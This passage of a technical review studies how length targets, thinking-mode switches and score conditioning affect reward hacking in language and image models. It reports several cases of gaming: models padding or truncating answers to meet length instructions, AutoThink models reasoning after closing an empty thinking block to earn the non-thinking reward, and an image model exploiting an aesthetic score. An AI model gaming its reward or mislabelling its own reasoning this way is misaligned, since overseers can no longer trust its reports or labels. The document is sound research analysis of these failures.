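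The construction does not by itself remove the length bias. If the reward model adds a bonus that depends only on the answer, it appears in both terms and cancels, so these comparisons neither encourage nor discourage it. Training also includes the original pairs, which still tend to favour long answers. Cai and colleagues hypothesise that a model which learns to recognise length explicitly will stop confusing it with quality, and the case for this rests on their measurements.

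The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite existing answers, building a test set in which the better answer was longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. On this set, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 55.6% accurate with standard training, 60.9% with the two-headed ODIN method and 72.4% with the new method. Accuracy at recognising which answer obeyed a length instruction rose from 49.0% to 93.3%. When the researchers rewrote the same answer at three different lengths, the new reward model's scores stayed nearly level.

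Both kinds of comparison were necessary. When trained only on comparisons involving broken limits, the reward model learned to give lower scores to any prompt that contained a length instruction, whether or not the answer obeyed it, and its accuracy on length instructions fell below 50%. Training on only one kind of comparison thus gave the reward model a new bias, though this bias arose in the reward model's own training and not through a policy exploiting it.

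Cai and colleagues also adapted the method to DPO. Ordinary DPO depends on a term for the prompt cancelling between the two answers. With two different prompts it no longer cancels, so their version works with the probability of the prompt given the answer. They tested the result with no limit, with a maximum and with a minimum. The maximum and minimum used the same word counts, which averaged 180. This is how it did on the Llama 3.1 8B base model:

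| Training | No limit | "Or less" | "Or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 436 words, 46% wins | 424 words, 35% wins | 449 words, 36% wins |
| DPO with a length penalty | 466 words, 49% wins | 519 words, 48% wins | 540 words, 48% wins |
| Length instructions, extended | 158 words, 40% wins | 7 words, 0.3% wins | 664 words, 10% wins |
| Response-conditioned DPO | 202 words, 58% wins | 119 words, 65% wins | 430 words, 46% wins |

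To calculate win rates, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The judging prompt listed conciseness among the criteria and included an instruction to mark down redundancy. Some of the advantage of response-conditioned DPO may therefore come from the judge favouring short answers, whereas the usual problem is a bias towards long ones.

### Padding and truncation to meet the target

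The third row of that table shows the clearest evasion of the measure in these experiments. Cai and colleagues had extended Yuan and colleagues' method by adding instructions with minimum lengths. When told to use no more than about 180 words, the resulting model wrote about seven. It obeyed 98.8% of the limits but almost never beat its opponent. When told to use at least that many, it wrote 664 words and again obeyed nearly every time, but the researchers describe the text as redundant. The model had apparently learned that "or less" means very short and "or more" means very long, and its responses depended little on the number or the question.

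Yuan and colleagues' own models did not show this collapse. Their answers under a limit averaged between 140 and 161 words. The two groups used different models and training data, and Yuan and colleagues stopped training early if the win rate on a validation set began to fall. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy, so training on length instructions risks the collapse but does not always cause it.

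Response-conditioned DPO avoided the seven-word answers, but under "or more" instructions it wrote 430 words, over twice the required minimum. It also won less often under those instructions than with no length limit.

Reasoning models can pad too. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation system, argues against exact targets because a model can "fill the budget with repetition". *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes training runs that used reinforcement learning to compress reasoning. Some models ended up repeating the same phrase or short paragraph dozens of times until they reached the 4,096-token cap, with accuracy at zero. When Liu and colleagues used a training objective that kept rewarding shorter answers even below the budget, one model's responses shrank to under ten tokens, and its training accuracy dropped from 40% to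 8% before it recovered. The last two cases put pressure on length through the reward, so they don't show that a target in the prompt causes the same collapse.

A reward that also checks the content should score such failures lower. L1 has this safeguard, since its checker would reject seven words of nonsense. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark and training set for instruction following, applies the idea to other constraints. Its reward scores both whether the response does the requested task and whether it meets the formatting rules. Training with it was less prone to reward hacking than training with a common alternative that checks only the rules.

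### When the prompt gives no target

Yuan and colleagues kept the original pairs in their training data, so their models still learned from biased preferences whenever no limit was present. Learning to obey limits did not reliably make the models less wordy without one. On AlpacaEval without limits, the average answer grew slightly for the two Llama 2 models compared with ordinary DPO (from 211 to 220 words and from 218 to 242) and shrank for the two Llama 3 models (from 188 to 158 and from 308 to 285). On MT-Bench, the Llama 2 base model's answers grew from 189 to 275 words. Its overall score hardly changed, but its score for mathematics, coding and reasoning fell from 5.30 to 4.77. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so that drop could be noise.

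The requested length can also be used to game an evaluation. Yuan and colleagues scaled the length limits in the prompt, and one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29%, although the benchmark is meant to correct for length. Anyone who picked the limit with the best score would again be choosing the target to maximise a proxy.

Cai and colleagues used their reward model to train a small policy with PPO on ordinary prompts. The policy's answers averaged 277 words, compared with 597 under a standard reward model and 336 under ODIN, and had a higher win rate than either. Because the policy was never given a target length, this is evidence for debiasing the reward rather than for conditioning the policy. It suggests that length instructions may be more useful for training the reward model than for controlling the model that users talk to.

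There is no comparable evidence for L1, because Aggarwal and Welleck put a length instruction in every training and test prompt. LACONIC never uses a target, so its shorter answers are its normal behaviour.

### The missing experiment

None of these four studies compared expressed confidence, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) or formatting before and after training with a length target. Cai and colleagues trained separate reward models to resist a bias towards certain formats, but did not check whether controlling length changed the format of answers. The only measures of factual accuracy are scores on multiple-choice tests, which don't show whether an explanation contains false statements. Only the MMLU gap between L1-Exact and plain GRPO might point to a side effect, but the reward there had no length bias to displace.

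An experiment that could answer the question would start with a reward model known to overvalue length, such as the one Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT. Researchers would train one policy on it without a target, a second with an exact target and a large enough penalty for each token off target to outweigh the length bonus, and a third with a length penalty. All three would share the same β and reference policy, and the reward model would score answers without seeing the target. Researchers would also have to sample from the reference policy with the same length instructions, because the instructions alone may change the tone of its answers.

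They would then sort the answers by length and compare answers of the same length for confidence relative to correctness, agreement with users' mistakes, headings and lists, and false statements. According to the restriction identity, the policies with and without a target should match at each length. If the conditioned policy were more confident or more sycophantic at the same length, and the length instruction alone didn't explain the difference, the optimization pressure would have moved to those attributes. Repeating the comparison at equal KL divergence instead of equal β would test whether the policy uses the freed KL budget for other exploits. The targets would have to include lengths that the unconditioned policy often produces, which on WebGPT may rule out the shortest ones.

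## Models that reason at length in a mode labelled non-thinking

L1's target length covers every token the model writes. Many reasoning models offer a coarser control, a switch between thinking and non-thinking modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning inside a marked block and then gives its solution. In non-thinking mode, it is supposed to answer directly. A model that supports both modes with a single set of weights is called a hybrid reasoning model.

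Developers can condition a policy on non-thinking mode, but the label only keeps the thinking block empty. It does not limit reasoning after the block, and in several experiments training made models reason there at length. This is evasion of the measure, one of the three kinds of relocation described earlier.

### What the switch controls

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen3 models switch between thinking and non-thinking modes. In thinking mode, the model opens a thinking block and fills it. In non-thinking mode, the software that formats the prompt adds an empty, already closed block of four tokens before the model writes anything. The prompts are otherwise identical.

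Those four tokens have a large effect. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the AIME 2024 problems in thinking mode, using 11,394 tokens on average, and 24% in non-thinking mode, using 4,062. But non-thinking answers are still long for direct answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,583 tokens per non-thinking answer for Qwen3-4B on MATH, compared with 703 for an older Qwen model that has no thinking mode.

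A long response doesn't prove that a model is reasoning, because the model may be repeating itself or writing out routine algebra. Researchers therefore also count words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which are common when a model checks or revises its work. These counts are imperfect, since a model can reason without such words.

Training can lead a model to reason in its non-thinking mode in two situations. In one, the model chooses its own mode and gets a higher reward for a correct answer in non-thinking mode than in thinking mode. In the other, developers fix the mode and reward only correctness.

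### When the model chooses the mode

*Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to train a model to reason only when a problem requires it. Its method, AutoThink, uses a prompt that lets the model either fill the thinking block or close it immediately. The basic reward is 2 for a correct non-thinking answer, 1 for a correct thinking answer, 0 for a wrong thinking answer and −1 for a wrong non-thinking answer. An answer counts as non-thinking if the model closes the block immediately, whatever it writes next.

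Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time by answering directly and 80% of the time by reasoning. Its average reward is 0.2 for direct answers and 0.8 for answers in thinking mode. If it closes the thinking block and then reasons anyway, its average reward is 1.4. When reasoning succeeds with probability p, the average reward is 3p − 1 under the non-thinking label and p under the thinking label, so the false label earns more reward whenever p is above one half.

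This is the earlier problem of an optimiser choosing the target, except that the target is now a mode instead of a length. To keep the model using both modes, the first of AutoThink's three training stages lowers the reward for thinking answers when they make up more than half of a batch. This adds to the incentive to choose the non-thinking mode.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter AutoThink model after that first stage. On AIME 2024, its non-thinking answers averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking answers 11,976. In one example, the model closes the thinking block, reasons using words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", closes the block again, and then gives the correct answer.

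Training didn't create all of this behaviour. Before AutoThink training, the same model already averaged 5,793 tokens on AIME 2024 when Tu and colleagues used a prompt that skipped the thinking block. The figure of 10,845 comes from an intermediate stage of training. After the third stage, which rewards shorter correct answers, the non-thinking average was 4,537.

Even in the finished model, however, the switch had lost most of its effect. Before training, skipping the thinking block reduced accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.6% to 37.5% and length from 10,633 tokens to 2,528. After training, forcing non-thinking mode reduced accuracy only from 52.1% to 50.9% and length from 5,408 tokens to 4,722. The two non-thinking prompts were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a change. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be hacking the reward by moving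 its reasoning outside the block.

### A length limit for each question

One remedy is to limit the length of non-thinking answers. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also gives a bonus for non-thinking answers, and Gan and colleagues report that its training used a single limit for all questions. A single limit is hard to set, because one high enough to allow an ordinary written solution to a competition problem also allows a model to reason at length about 1 + 1.

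Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each question, based on the model's own thinking answers. These end with a solution after the block, which normally contains no further exploration and so indicates how long a direct answer needs to be. During training, the program samples several answers to a question, averages the length of the solution part over the thinking answers, and doubles it. If none of the samples used thinking mode, the limit is 1,000 tokens. The rewards are then:

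| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

If solutions to a question average 400 tokens, the limit is 800. With the penalty, a correct answer that uses 3,000 tokens of reasoning outside the block earns −2, while the same reasoning inside the block would earn 1. The penalty adds a token limit to the non-thinking label, which previously had none.

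Gan and colleagues compared models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point on AIME 2024:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens, non-thinking | Tokens, thinking | Share of answers non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, stage 1 | 27.1% | 10,845 | 11,976 | 22.8% |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | 34.1% | 4,537 | 10,655 | 13.3% |
| AdaptThink, default bonus | 29.5% | 4,076 | 11,137 | 44.2% |
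| Limit per question | 37.7% | 995 | 8,633 | 1.7% |

With the limit, the model almost stopped using non-thinking mode on these problems, so the 995-token average for that mode comes from very few answers. Most of the reasoning had moved back into the thinking block. On the easier AMC 2023 problems, the model still chose non-thinking mode 29.4% of the time, and those answers averaged 859 tokens.

Gan and colleagues estimate the remaining hacking from the share of non-thinking answers that contain words such as "wait" or "double-check". This share was below 10% on every benchmark. Thinkless, which first fine-tunes the model on about two million examples of both modes, had an even lower share but was less accurate.

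Another run used AutoThink's basic reward, without the limit. The share of non-thinking answers with such words, averaged over three benchmarks, rose from 3.9% after 100 training steps to 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. With the limit, it was 0%, 7.2% and 5.1%. Since the two runs differed only in the reward, this is good evidence that the higher reward for non-thinking answers caused the evasion. The experiment tested a reward for a label the model chose for itself, and a penalty that fixed the evasion, but not a mode imposed from outside.

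### When developers fix the mode

If the prompt always contains the empty block, the model can't choose the label or earn extra reward for it. Training that rewards only correct answers still brings reasoning back, and the reason follows from the restriction identity.

Here the policy is conditioned on whether the thinking block is empty. A response with an empty block meets that condition even if 10,000 tokens of reasoning follow the block. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy for each question becomes the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. Suppose also that 5% of the reference policy's non-thinking answers to a question contain long reasoning, and that 70% of these are correct, compared with 20% of the rest. Then about 16% of the correct answers contain long reasoning. On a question that only long reasoning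 can solve, all of them do. So the optimal policy reasons more where reasoning helps, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

Zhu and colleagues found signs of this in the training signal of GRPO. They sampled 20 answers to each of 256 questions from Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode and scored how strongly each answer resembled the model's own thinking. Correct answers ranked 3 percentile points higher on this score than wrong answers to the same question. The difference is small, but a single training step using the rewards for these answers moved the model's internal activations slightly towards thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the answers to each question, the step moved the activations slightly the other way.

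They then trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO in non-thinking mode, using a very small KL penalty. On 90 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, its answers grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the number of reflective words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13.0. The smaller models changed in the same direction, but less. The trained 8-billion-parameter model was still well short of the original in thinking mode, which solved 74% of the problems with over 100 reflective words per answer.

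### Measuring how much of the gain comes from thinking

Longer answers and higher accuracy could appear together without one causing the other. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested the connection by changing the models' internal activations. They studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, another hybrid model, and trained each in non-thinking mode by three methods:

- GRPO, with a reward for correct answers.
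- Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.
- Self-distillation, in which the model learns from a frozen copy of itself.

The fine-tuned models are weaker evidence about optimization pressure, because they were explicitly trained to reason. GRPO is the relevant test, since its reward doesn't require reasoning.

At each token, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Liu and Honavar averaged the activations at layer 20 over the untrained model's thinking answers, did the same for its non-thinking answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction v that points from non-thinking towards thinking. They used it in two interventions while the models answered in non-thinking mode:

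$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h \leftarrow h - \Delta\pi\, v$$

Here h is the activation at a token. In the first, called steering, α sets how far the untrained model is pushed towards thinking. In the second, called counter-steering, Δπ is the distance training moved the model along v, so subtracting Δπ v returns the trained model's average to its value before training. Neither intervention changes the weights.

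The results for Qwen3-8B on 120 competition problems were as follows:

| Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflective words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, non-thinking | 17.8% | 4,268 | 3.1 |
| Untrained, non-thinking, steered (α = 2) | 45.1% | 14,587 | 17.8 |
| GRPO, non-thinking | 47.2% | 9,293 | 11.9 |
| GRPO, non-thinking, counter-steered | 34.9% | 6,991 | 6.5 |
| Untrained, thinking | 55.7% | 17,782 | 18.3 |

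GRPO raised accuracy by 29.4 points, and counter-steering removed 12.3 of them, or 42% of the gain. Liu and Honavar call this share the leakage ratio. They calculated it for nine trained models that had become more accurate and had moved towards thinking. It ranged from 42% to 79%, with the highest value coming from self-distillation. The ratios were mostly near 50% for models trained with GRPO and near 60% for fine-tuned models.

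Steering the untrained models recovered between 92% and 110% of the best trained model's gain. For Qwen3-8B, this took a push about three times as large as the shift GRPO had caused, which is why the recovery seems larger than the leakage ratio allows. When the untrained model was pushed only as far as GRPO had moved it, accuracy rose by 9.5 points, fairly close to the 12.3 points that counter-steering removed.

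Changing activations can also damage a model, which would lower accuracy for a different reason. Three checks suggest that damage is not the main explanation:

- Counter-steering made models repeat themselves more often, but 91% of the lost accuracy remained when the researchers counted only answers that ended normally.
- Two versions of MiniCPM had moved away from thinking during training and become less accurate. The same procedure pushed them back towards thinking, and their accuracy rose by 1.7 points each.
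- Removing the shift along other directions barely changed accuracy. On the Qwen models this says little, because training had hardly moved them along those directions and there was almost nothing to remove. On MiniCPM the change was substantial, and accuracy still didn't fall.

The ratio describes one direction at one layer, so it could miss reasoning that the direction doesn't capture. The remaining 21% to 58% of the gain therefore may not come from better direct answering.

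Zhu and colleagues reached a larger estimate by a different method. They ran the trained and original versions of Qwen3-8B side by side on the same text. At nearly every layer, they took the part of the trained model's activations that best separates the two modes, eight directions in all, and replaced it with the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the swap removed 75% of the gain. Putting the trained model's values into the original model gave it half of the gain without any training. Swapping eight directions chosen only because activations vary most along them removed 22% of the gain. These percentages are rough because each figure rests on two answers to each of 90 problems. A swap at nearly every layer also isn't directly comparable with a push at a single layer.

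Another experiment exaggerated the effect of training by tripling the change that GRPO had made to the weights. In non-thinking mode, the resulting model reached 72% accuracy, just below the original model's 74% in thinking mode. About half of its answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the model had never opened one. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 non-thinking answers. Across all the multipliers tested, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the answer, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode. This is hard to explain unless training had partly switched thinking mode back on.

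The empty block loses its effect because the model can learn to respond to it differently. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the information from the block passes through a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they prevented the 5% of heads that attend most to the block from reading it, the original 8-billion-parameter model's activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode. The heads responsible for most of the change from training were in the same group.

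### Whether this is reward hacking

When developers fix the mode and reward only correctness, the result probably should not count as reward hacking. The prompt contained an empty block and no instruction against reasoning. The reward measured correctness, and correct answers became more common. If correctness is all the developers want, the true reward rose along with the proxy, so the result does not meet the definition of reward hacking.

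Some developers want this behaviour. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) presents a training method that suppresses explicit reasoning on easy questions and is designed to let it resume in non-thinking mode on hard ones. The trained model can also be a good compromise between accuracy and token use. In Liu and Honavar's audit, Qwen3-8B after GRPO reached 85% of its original thinking-mode accuracy with about half the tokens. They acknowledge that training may have made the model's reasoning more concise, since GRPO limited answers to 8,192 tokens.

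The objection is weaker if developers also care about speed and cost, the usual reasons to offer a non-thinking mode. In that case, the reward omits something they value, and training doubled the length of the answers. Whether the true reward rose depends on whether the extra correct answers are worth the extra tokens. This case resembles the neglect of unmeasured attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model more than it resembles exploiting a bias in the reward, because the checker never overvalued length.

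AutoThink is a clearer case. Its training gave extra reward for answering without reasoning, and the model earned that reward while still reasoning in the mode labelled non-thinking. This made the label an unreliable sign of whether the model had reasoned, but the finished model was still more accurate than the one it started from and used about half as many tokens.

A different interpretation is that training unlocks latent ability. Liu and Honavar note that an earlier study of Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode described a related effect this way. They answer that a hybrid model's reasoning isn't locked, because anyone can reach it by switching modes. A real advance would have to beat the original model's thinking mode, or match it with fewer tokens. In these experiments, accuracy never exceeded that of thinking mode. The GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B reached 55.3% with steering, against 55.7% for thinking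 mode.

Both interpretations fit the measurements, and they differ mainly in how much credit the training method deserves. The higher accuracy is a real improvement for someone who can only use non-thinking mode. But under either interpretation, the label has become less informative for anyone who relies on it to know how the model works.

### Conditioning on the amount of reasoning

When developers fix the mode, these experiments satisfy the first two premises of the argument for conditioning, since the block is always empty as requested. But the amount of reasoning can still vary, so the reward can still increase it. L1's token count avoids this problem because moving reasoning out of a block doesn't reduce the total.

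Developers can also try to make the label more reliable. Wang and colleagues gave each mode its own copy of the network's feed-forward layers and trained the non-thinking copy on direct answers with no reflective words. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Alibaba released it as a non-thinking model, but it averages 9,932 tokens on AIME 2024.

| Model, non-thinking mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflective words per answer |
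|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.3% | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| Fine-tuned, shared layers | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Fine-tuned, separate layers | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

Fine-tuning with separate layers made the non-thinking answers shorter and more accurate than fine-tuning with shared layers did, but they were still much less accurate than the answers of the starting model, which reasons freely. The model with separate layers learned by imitating examples. If developers then trained it with a reward for correctness alone, nothing in that reward would stop the non-thinking layers from learning to reason again.

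A limit on total tokens would cap how much a model can reason in non-thinking mode. A mode limited to 1,000 tokens could still include some reasoning, but it would guarantee the speed that people choose it for. It would also be less accurate on problems that need more reasoning than that.

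## Conditioning on reward scores and on the weights of several objectives

Besides conditioning a model on attributes of the response, such as target length or thinking mode, developers can condition it on reward by telling it what score to reach or how much each of several objectives counts. A request for a high score is also a request for whatever the reward model overvalues, so this kind of conditioning may not prevent reward hacking.

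### An image generator that takes scores as inputs

The clearest experiment on this is in image generation. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge et al., 2026) trained the same small network (0.36 billion parameters) on 16 million captioned images with no scores as input, with one score, and with seven. It used no reinforcement learning.

They first labelled the data by scoring every image with seven reward models. One rates visual appeal, three predict which images people will prefer, and three check different aspects of the content, such as whether the image matches its caption. For each reward model, they sorted the images by score into equal-sized bins and labelled each image with its bin number. The top label therefore means that an image scored among the highest in this dataset.

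During training, the program mixes an image x with random noise ε to get

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon$$

where t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network sees the mixture, the caption c and the bin numbers s, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly steps the opposite way. As with SteerLM's labels, nothing rewards the network for matching the scores. It learns what images with those scores look like.

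The sampler then adds guidance. At each step it runs the network twice, once with high target scores s⁺ and once with low ones s⁻, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat v = (1+\omega)\,v(x_t,c,s^{+})-\omega\,v(x_t,c,s^{-})$$

Here v is the network's prediction and ω is the strength of the guidance. Dufour and colleagues show that this corresponds to sampling from

$$p_\omega(x|c)\;\propto\;p(x|c,s^{+})\left(\frac{p(s^{+}|x,c)}{p(s^{-}|x,c)}\right)^{\omega}$$

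This has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised training. The reference policy is the distribution of high-scoring images, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio in brackets, and β is 1/ω. Guidance therefore brings back the optimisation that training left out. The models did best at guidance strengths of about 5 to 7, where β is roughly 0.2.

### Asking for the highest score

By default, the sampler sets every high target to its maximum and every low target to its minimum. With those settings, the models scored as follows:

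| Scores given as input | Aesthetic score | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 5.18 | 52 | 0.52 |
| Aesthetic score only | 6.65 | 33 | 0.00 |
| Scientific accuracy only | 4.62 | 58 | 0.56 |
| All seven | 6.28 | 57 | 1.06 |

The GenEval benchmark checks whether an image matches the objects, object counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt. ImageReward, one of the seven reward models, predicts human preference.

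The model conditioned only on the aesthetic score produced the images with the highest aesthetic scores, but they often didn't match the prompt. Its GenEval scores were 24 for counting and 42 for colours, compared with the baseline's 49 and 68. This is reward hacking even though training didn't maximise a reward, because the model learned what the most attractive images in the dataset look like and guidance pushed its output further in that direction.

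The third row shows that conditioning on one attribute can change another. Asking for maximum scientific accuracy made the images less attractive than the baseline's, presumably because scientifically accurate images in the dataset tend to be plainer.

Conditioning on all seven scores kept most of the aesthetic gain and produced images that followed their prompts better than the baseline's did. An image that ignores its caption can't easily get a top score from reward models that measure how well the two match. Dufour and colleagues write that conditioning on several rewards "naturally prevents" reward hacking, but their other results suggest that it only reduces the problem. They trained another version on captions, half of them machine-written, and set each reward's target on a scale from 0 to 1. With all seven targets at 1, this model scored 68 on GenEval and 6.28 for aesthetics. When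 they lowered the aesthetic target to 0.625 and left the other six at 1, GenEval rose to 75 and the aesthetic score fell to 5.24.

So the exploit returns when the user sets the target to its maximum. As the aesthetic target increased across its range, the aesthetic score rose steadily from 3.7 to 6.3, while GenEval peaked at 0.625 and then declined. Leaving the aesthetic score out of training had a similar effect. In the version with ordinary captions, it raised GenEval from 57 to 63 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.05.

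The figure of 75 is slightly inflated because the researchers tried several targets and reported the one with the best GenEval score. They chose the target to maximise a measure, as the optimiser did when it chose the length in the earlier cases, although GenEval was not one of the model's inputs.

Selecting among finished images can also bring the exploit back, depending on which reward model is used to select them. Generating 128 images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest aesthetic score lowered GenEval from 68 to 63. Keeping the one with the highest ImageReward score instead raised GenEval from 68 to 75.

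Users of a score-conditioned model can at least lower a target without retraining, so someone who notices that images ignore their prompts can test whether the aesthetic target is responsible. The experiment doesn't show whether conditioning leads to less hacking than reinforcement learning, because Dufour and colleagues did not train the same network on the aesthetic score by reinforcement learning.

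### What imitating successes optimises

MIRO belongs to a family of methods that imitate good outcomes instead of maximising a reward. Others include fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers and models that choose actions given a desired score. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses what such methods optimise when success is a yes-or-no outcome. For a single response y to a prompt x, the policy that imitates successes is

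$$\pi_{+}(y|x)=\pi_0(y|x)\,\frac{P(\text{success}\,|\,x,y)}{P(\text{success}\,|\,x)}$$

where π₀ is the policy that produced the data. The new policy makes each response more probable in proportion to how often it succeeds. KL-penalised training would instead multiply by an exponential of the reward, which can favour high-scoring responses far more strongly.

Russo proves that π₊ gives the largest possible improvement for a limited amount of change. The limit applies to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another:

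$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}-1\right)^2$$

This limit equals the variance of the success rate across responses divided by the square of the average success rate, so developers don't choose it. The relative improvement in success equals the same number. The policy therefore changes and improves a lot only if some responses succeed far more often than others. In Russo's example, a policy picks equally often between two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, one hundredth of the available gain.

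The chi-squared limit also makes the policy less likely to adopt behaviour that was rare in the data. If an exploit starts with probability δ, a fixed limit on the divergence caps its probability under the new policy. The cap grows with √δ for the chi-squared divergence and with 1/log(1/δ) for the KL divergence. Leaving out constants, an exploit that starts at one in a million could reach about 0.1% under the chi-squared limit and 7% under the KL limit. Imitating successes is therefore less likely than ordinary reinforcement learning to make a rare exploit common in one round.

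Exact imitation of successes can't lower the success rate, but this guarantee covers only the outcome that defined success. If developers define success with a proxy, Russo shows that the improvement in the true objective, relative to what imitating true successes would give, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}\;\times\;\mathrm{corr}\big(A,\tilde A\big)$$

Here I is the variance ratio described above, A is how much better than average a response is, and the tilde marks the proxy's version of each. The first factor is large when the proxy distinguishes sharply between responses. The second is the correlation between what the proxy rewards and what the developers want. If this correlation is negative, imitation makes things worse.

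A common proxy counts any response scoring above a threshold as a success. Russo illustrates the risk with 100 options that give rewards between 0 and 1. One reliably gives about 0.9. The other 99 give 0.5 on average, but each usually gives a reward close to 0 or close to 1. Choosing at random gives an average reward of 0.504. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option succeeds about 92% of the time and the others about 30%, so imitating successes raises the average to about 0.512. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option succeeds less than 2% of the time and the others about 7%, so imitating successes moves the policy away from the best option and lowers the average to about 0.501.

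In MIRO, the top aesthetic bin is a proxy with a high threshold. The model conditioned on that score alone did much worse at following prompts, as the formula predicts if the most attractive images in the data match their captions less well than average. The model's default images also go beyond imitating the data, because guidance pushes them further towards high scores and the data doesn't limit how far. Russo's guarantee therefore applies at most to sampling without guidance (ω = 0).

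### Turning a user's weights into target scores

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored each response in a dataset with several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and wrote the scores into the prompt. They then fine-tuned a language model to reproduce the response. MIRO later did roughly the same for images.

Few responses in the data scored highly on every reward. In a further stage, the model therefore generated responses to prompts that set every target to its maximum except one, which was random. The program scored these responses and discarded those that fell below a threshold on every reward. It then fine-tuned the model again on the rest, along with similarly filtered examples from the original data.

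Users of this model supply weights, and a formula turns them into target scores. With N objectives and weights wᵢ that add up to one, the version that Yang and colleagues chose sets the target for objective i to

$$R_i=\begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge 1/N\\ r_i^{\min}+N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i<1/N\end{cases}$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest scores in the training data. A user who gives helpfulness 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3 is asking for the highest helpfulness score and for a harmlessness score 60% of the way up its range. With equal weights, both targets are at the maximum.

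At least one weight is always 1/N or more, so at least one target is always at its maximum. MIRO's images followed their prompts less well at that setting. Yang and colleagues report that their method achieved better combinations of scores than two reinforcement learning methods did, in about a tenth of the computing time. But we can't tell from reward scores whether the responses exploit the reward models.

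### Weights as a direction

Weights can also go into the model directly, without a conversion to scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, call their method directional preference alignment. It is especially relevant here because one of its two objectives is verbosity. The user writes two numbers into the prompt, v₁ for helpfulness and v₂ for verbosity, whose squares add up to one. Training rewards the model for

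$$R(x,v,y)=v_1\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+v_2\,r_{\text{verb}}(x,y)$$

A single reward model scored both helpfulness and verbosity from 0 to 100. The verbosity weight was always zero or negative in training, because helpful answers already tend to be long. The weights ranged from v = (1, 0), which ignores verbosity, to about (0.71, −0.71), which penalises a point of verbosity as much as it rewards a point of helpfulness.

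Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, by rejection sampling. For each prompt, they drew five pairs of weights, generated 16 responses for each pair, and kept the one with the highest weighted reward for that pair. They then fine-tuned the model to produce the kept response when given those weights. They did this four times, each time starting from the original fine-tuned model.

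They argue that a direction avoids a weakness of target scores, which can describe a response that doesn't exist. For example, someone might ask SteerLM for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and the lowest verbosity. If no such summary exists, the model has no relevant examples and may produce anything. A direction avoids this problem because some response always has the highest weighted reward.

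The weights set the exchange rate between two objectives but don't specify a target value for either. With v = (0.8, −0.6), another point of verbosity raises the weighted reward only if it adds more than 0.75 points of helpfulness. This suits a user who doesn't know how long a good summary should be. But the user is in effect choosing the size of a length penalty, so padding still raises the weighted reward if the helpfulness score overvalues each point of verbosity by more than 0.75 points.

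Changing the weights can also shift other attributes, as in the earlier example with length and confidence. Let the helpfulness score be 2L + C and the verbosity score L. Picking the best of 16 responses yields a score about 1.77 standard deviations above average, whatever the weights are. One round of selection with weights (1, 0) raises mean length by 1.53 and leaves mean confidence at 0. With weights (0.71, −0.71), it raises both by 0.88, so a user who asked for less verbosity also gets more confident answers. Rejection sampling always keeps one response in 16, so it resembles training with a fixed KL budget: when length is rewarded less, selection acts more strongly on the other attributes the reward favours. Wang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so this remains a prediction.

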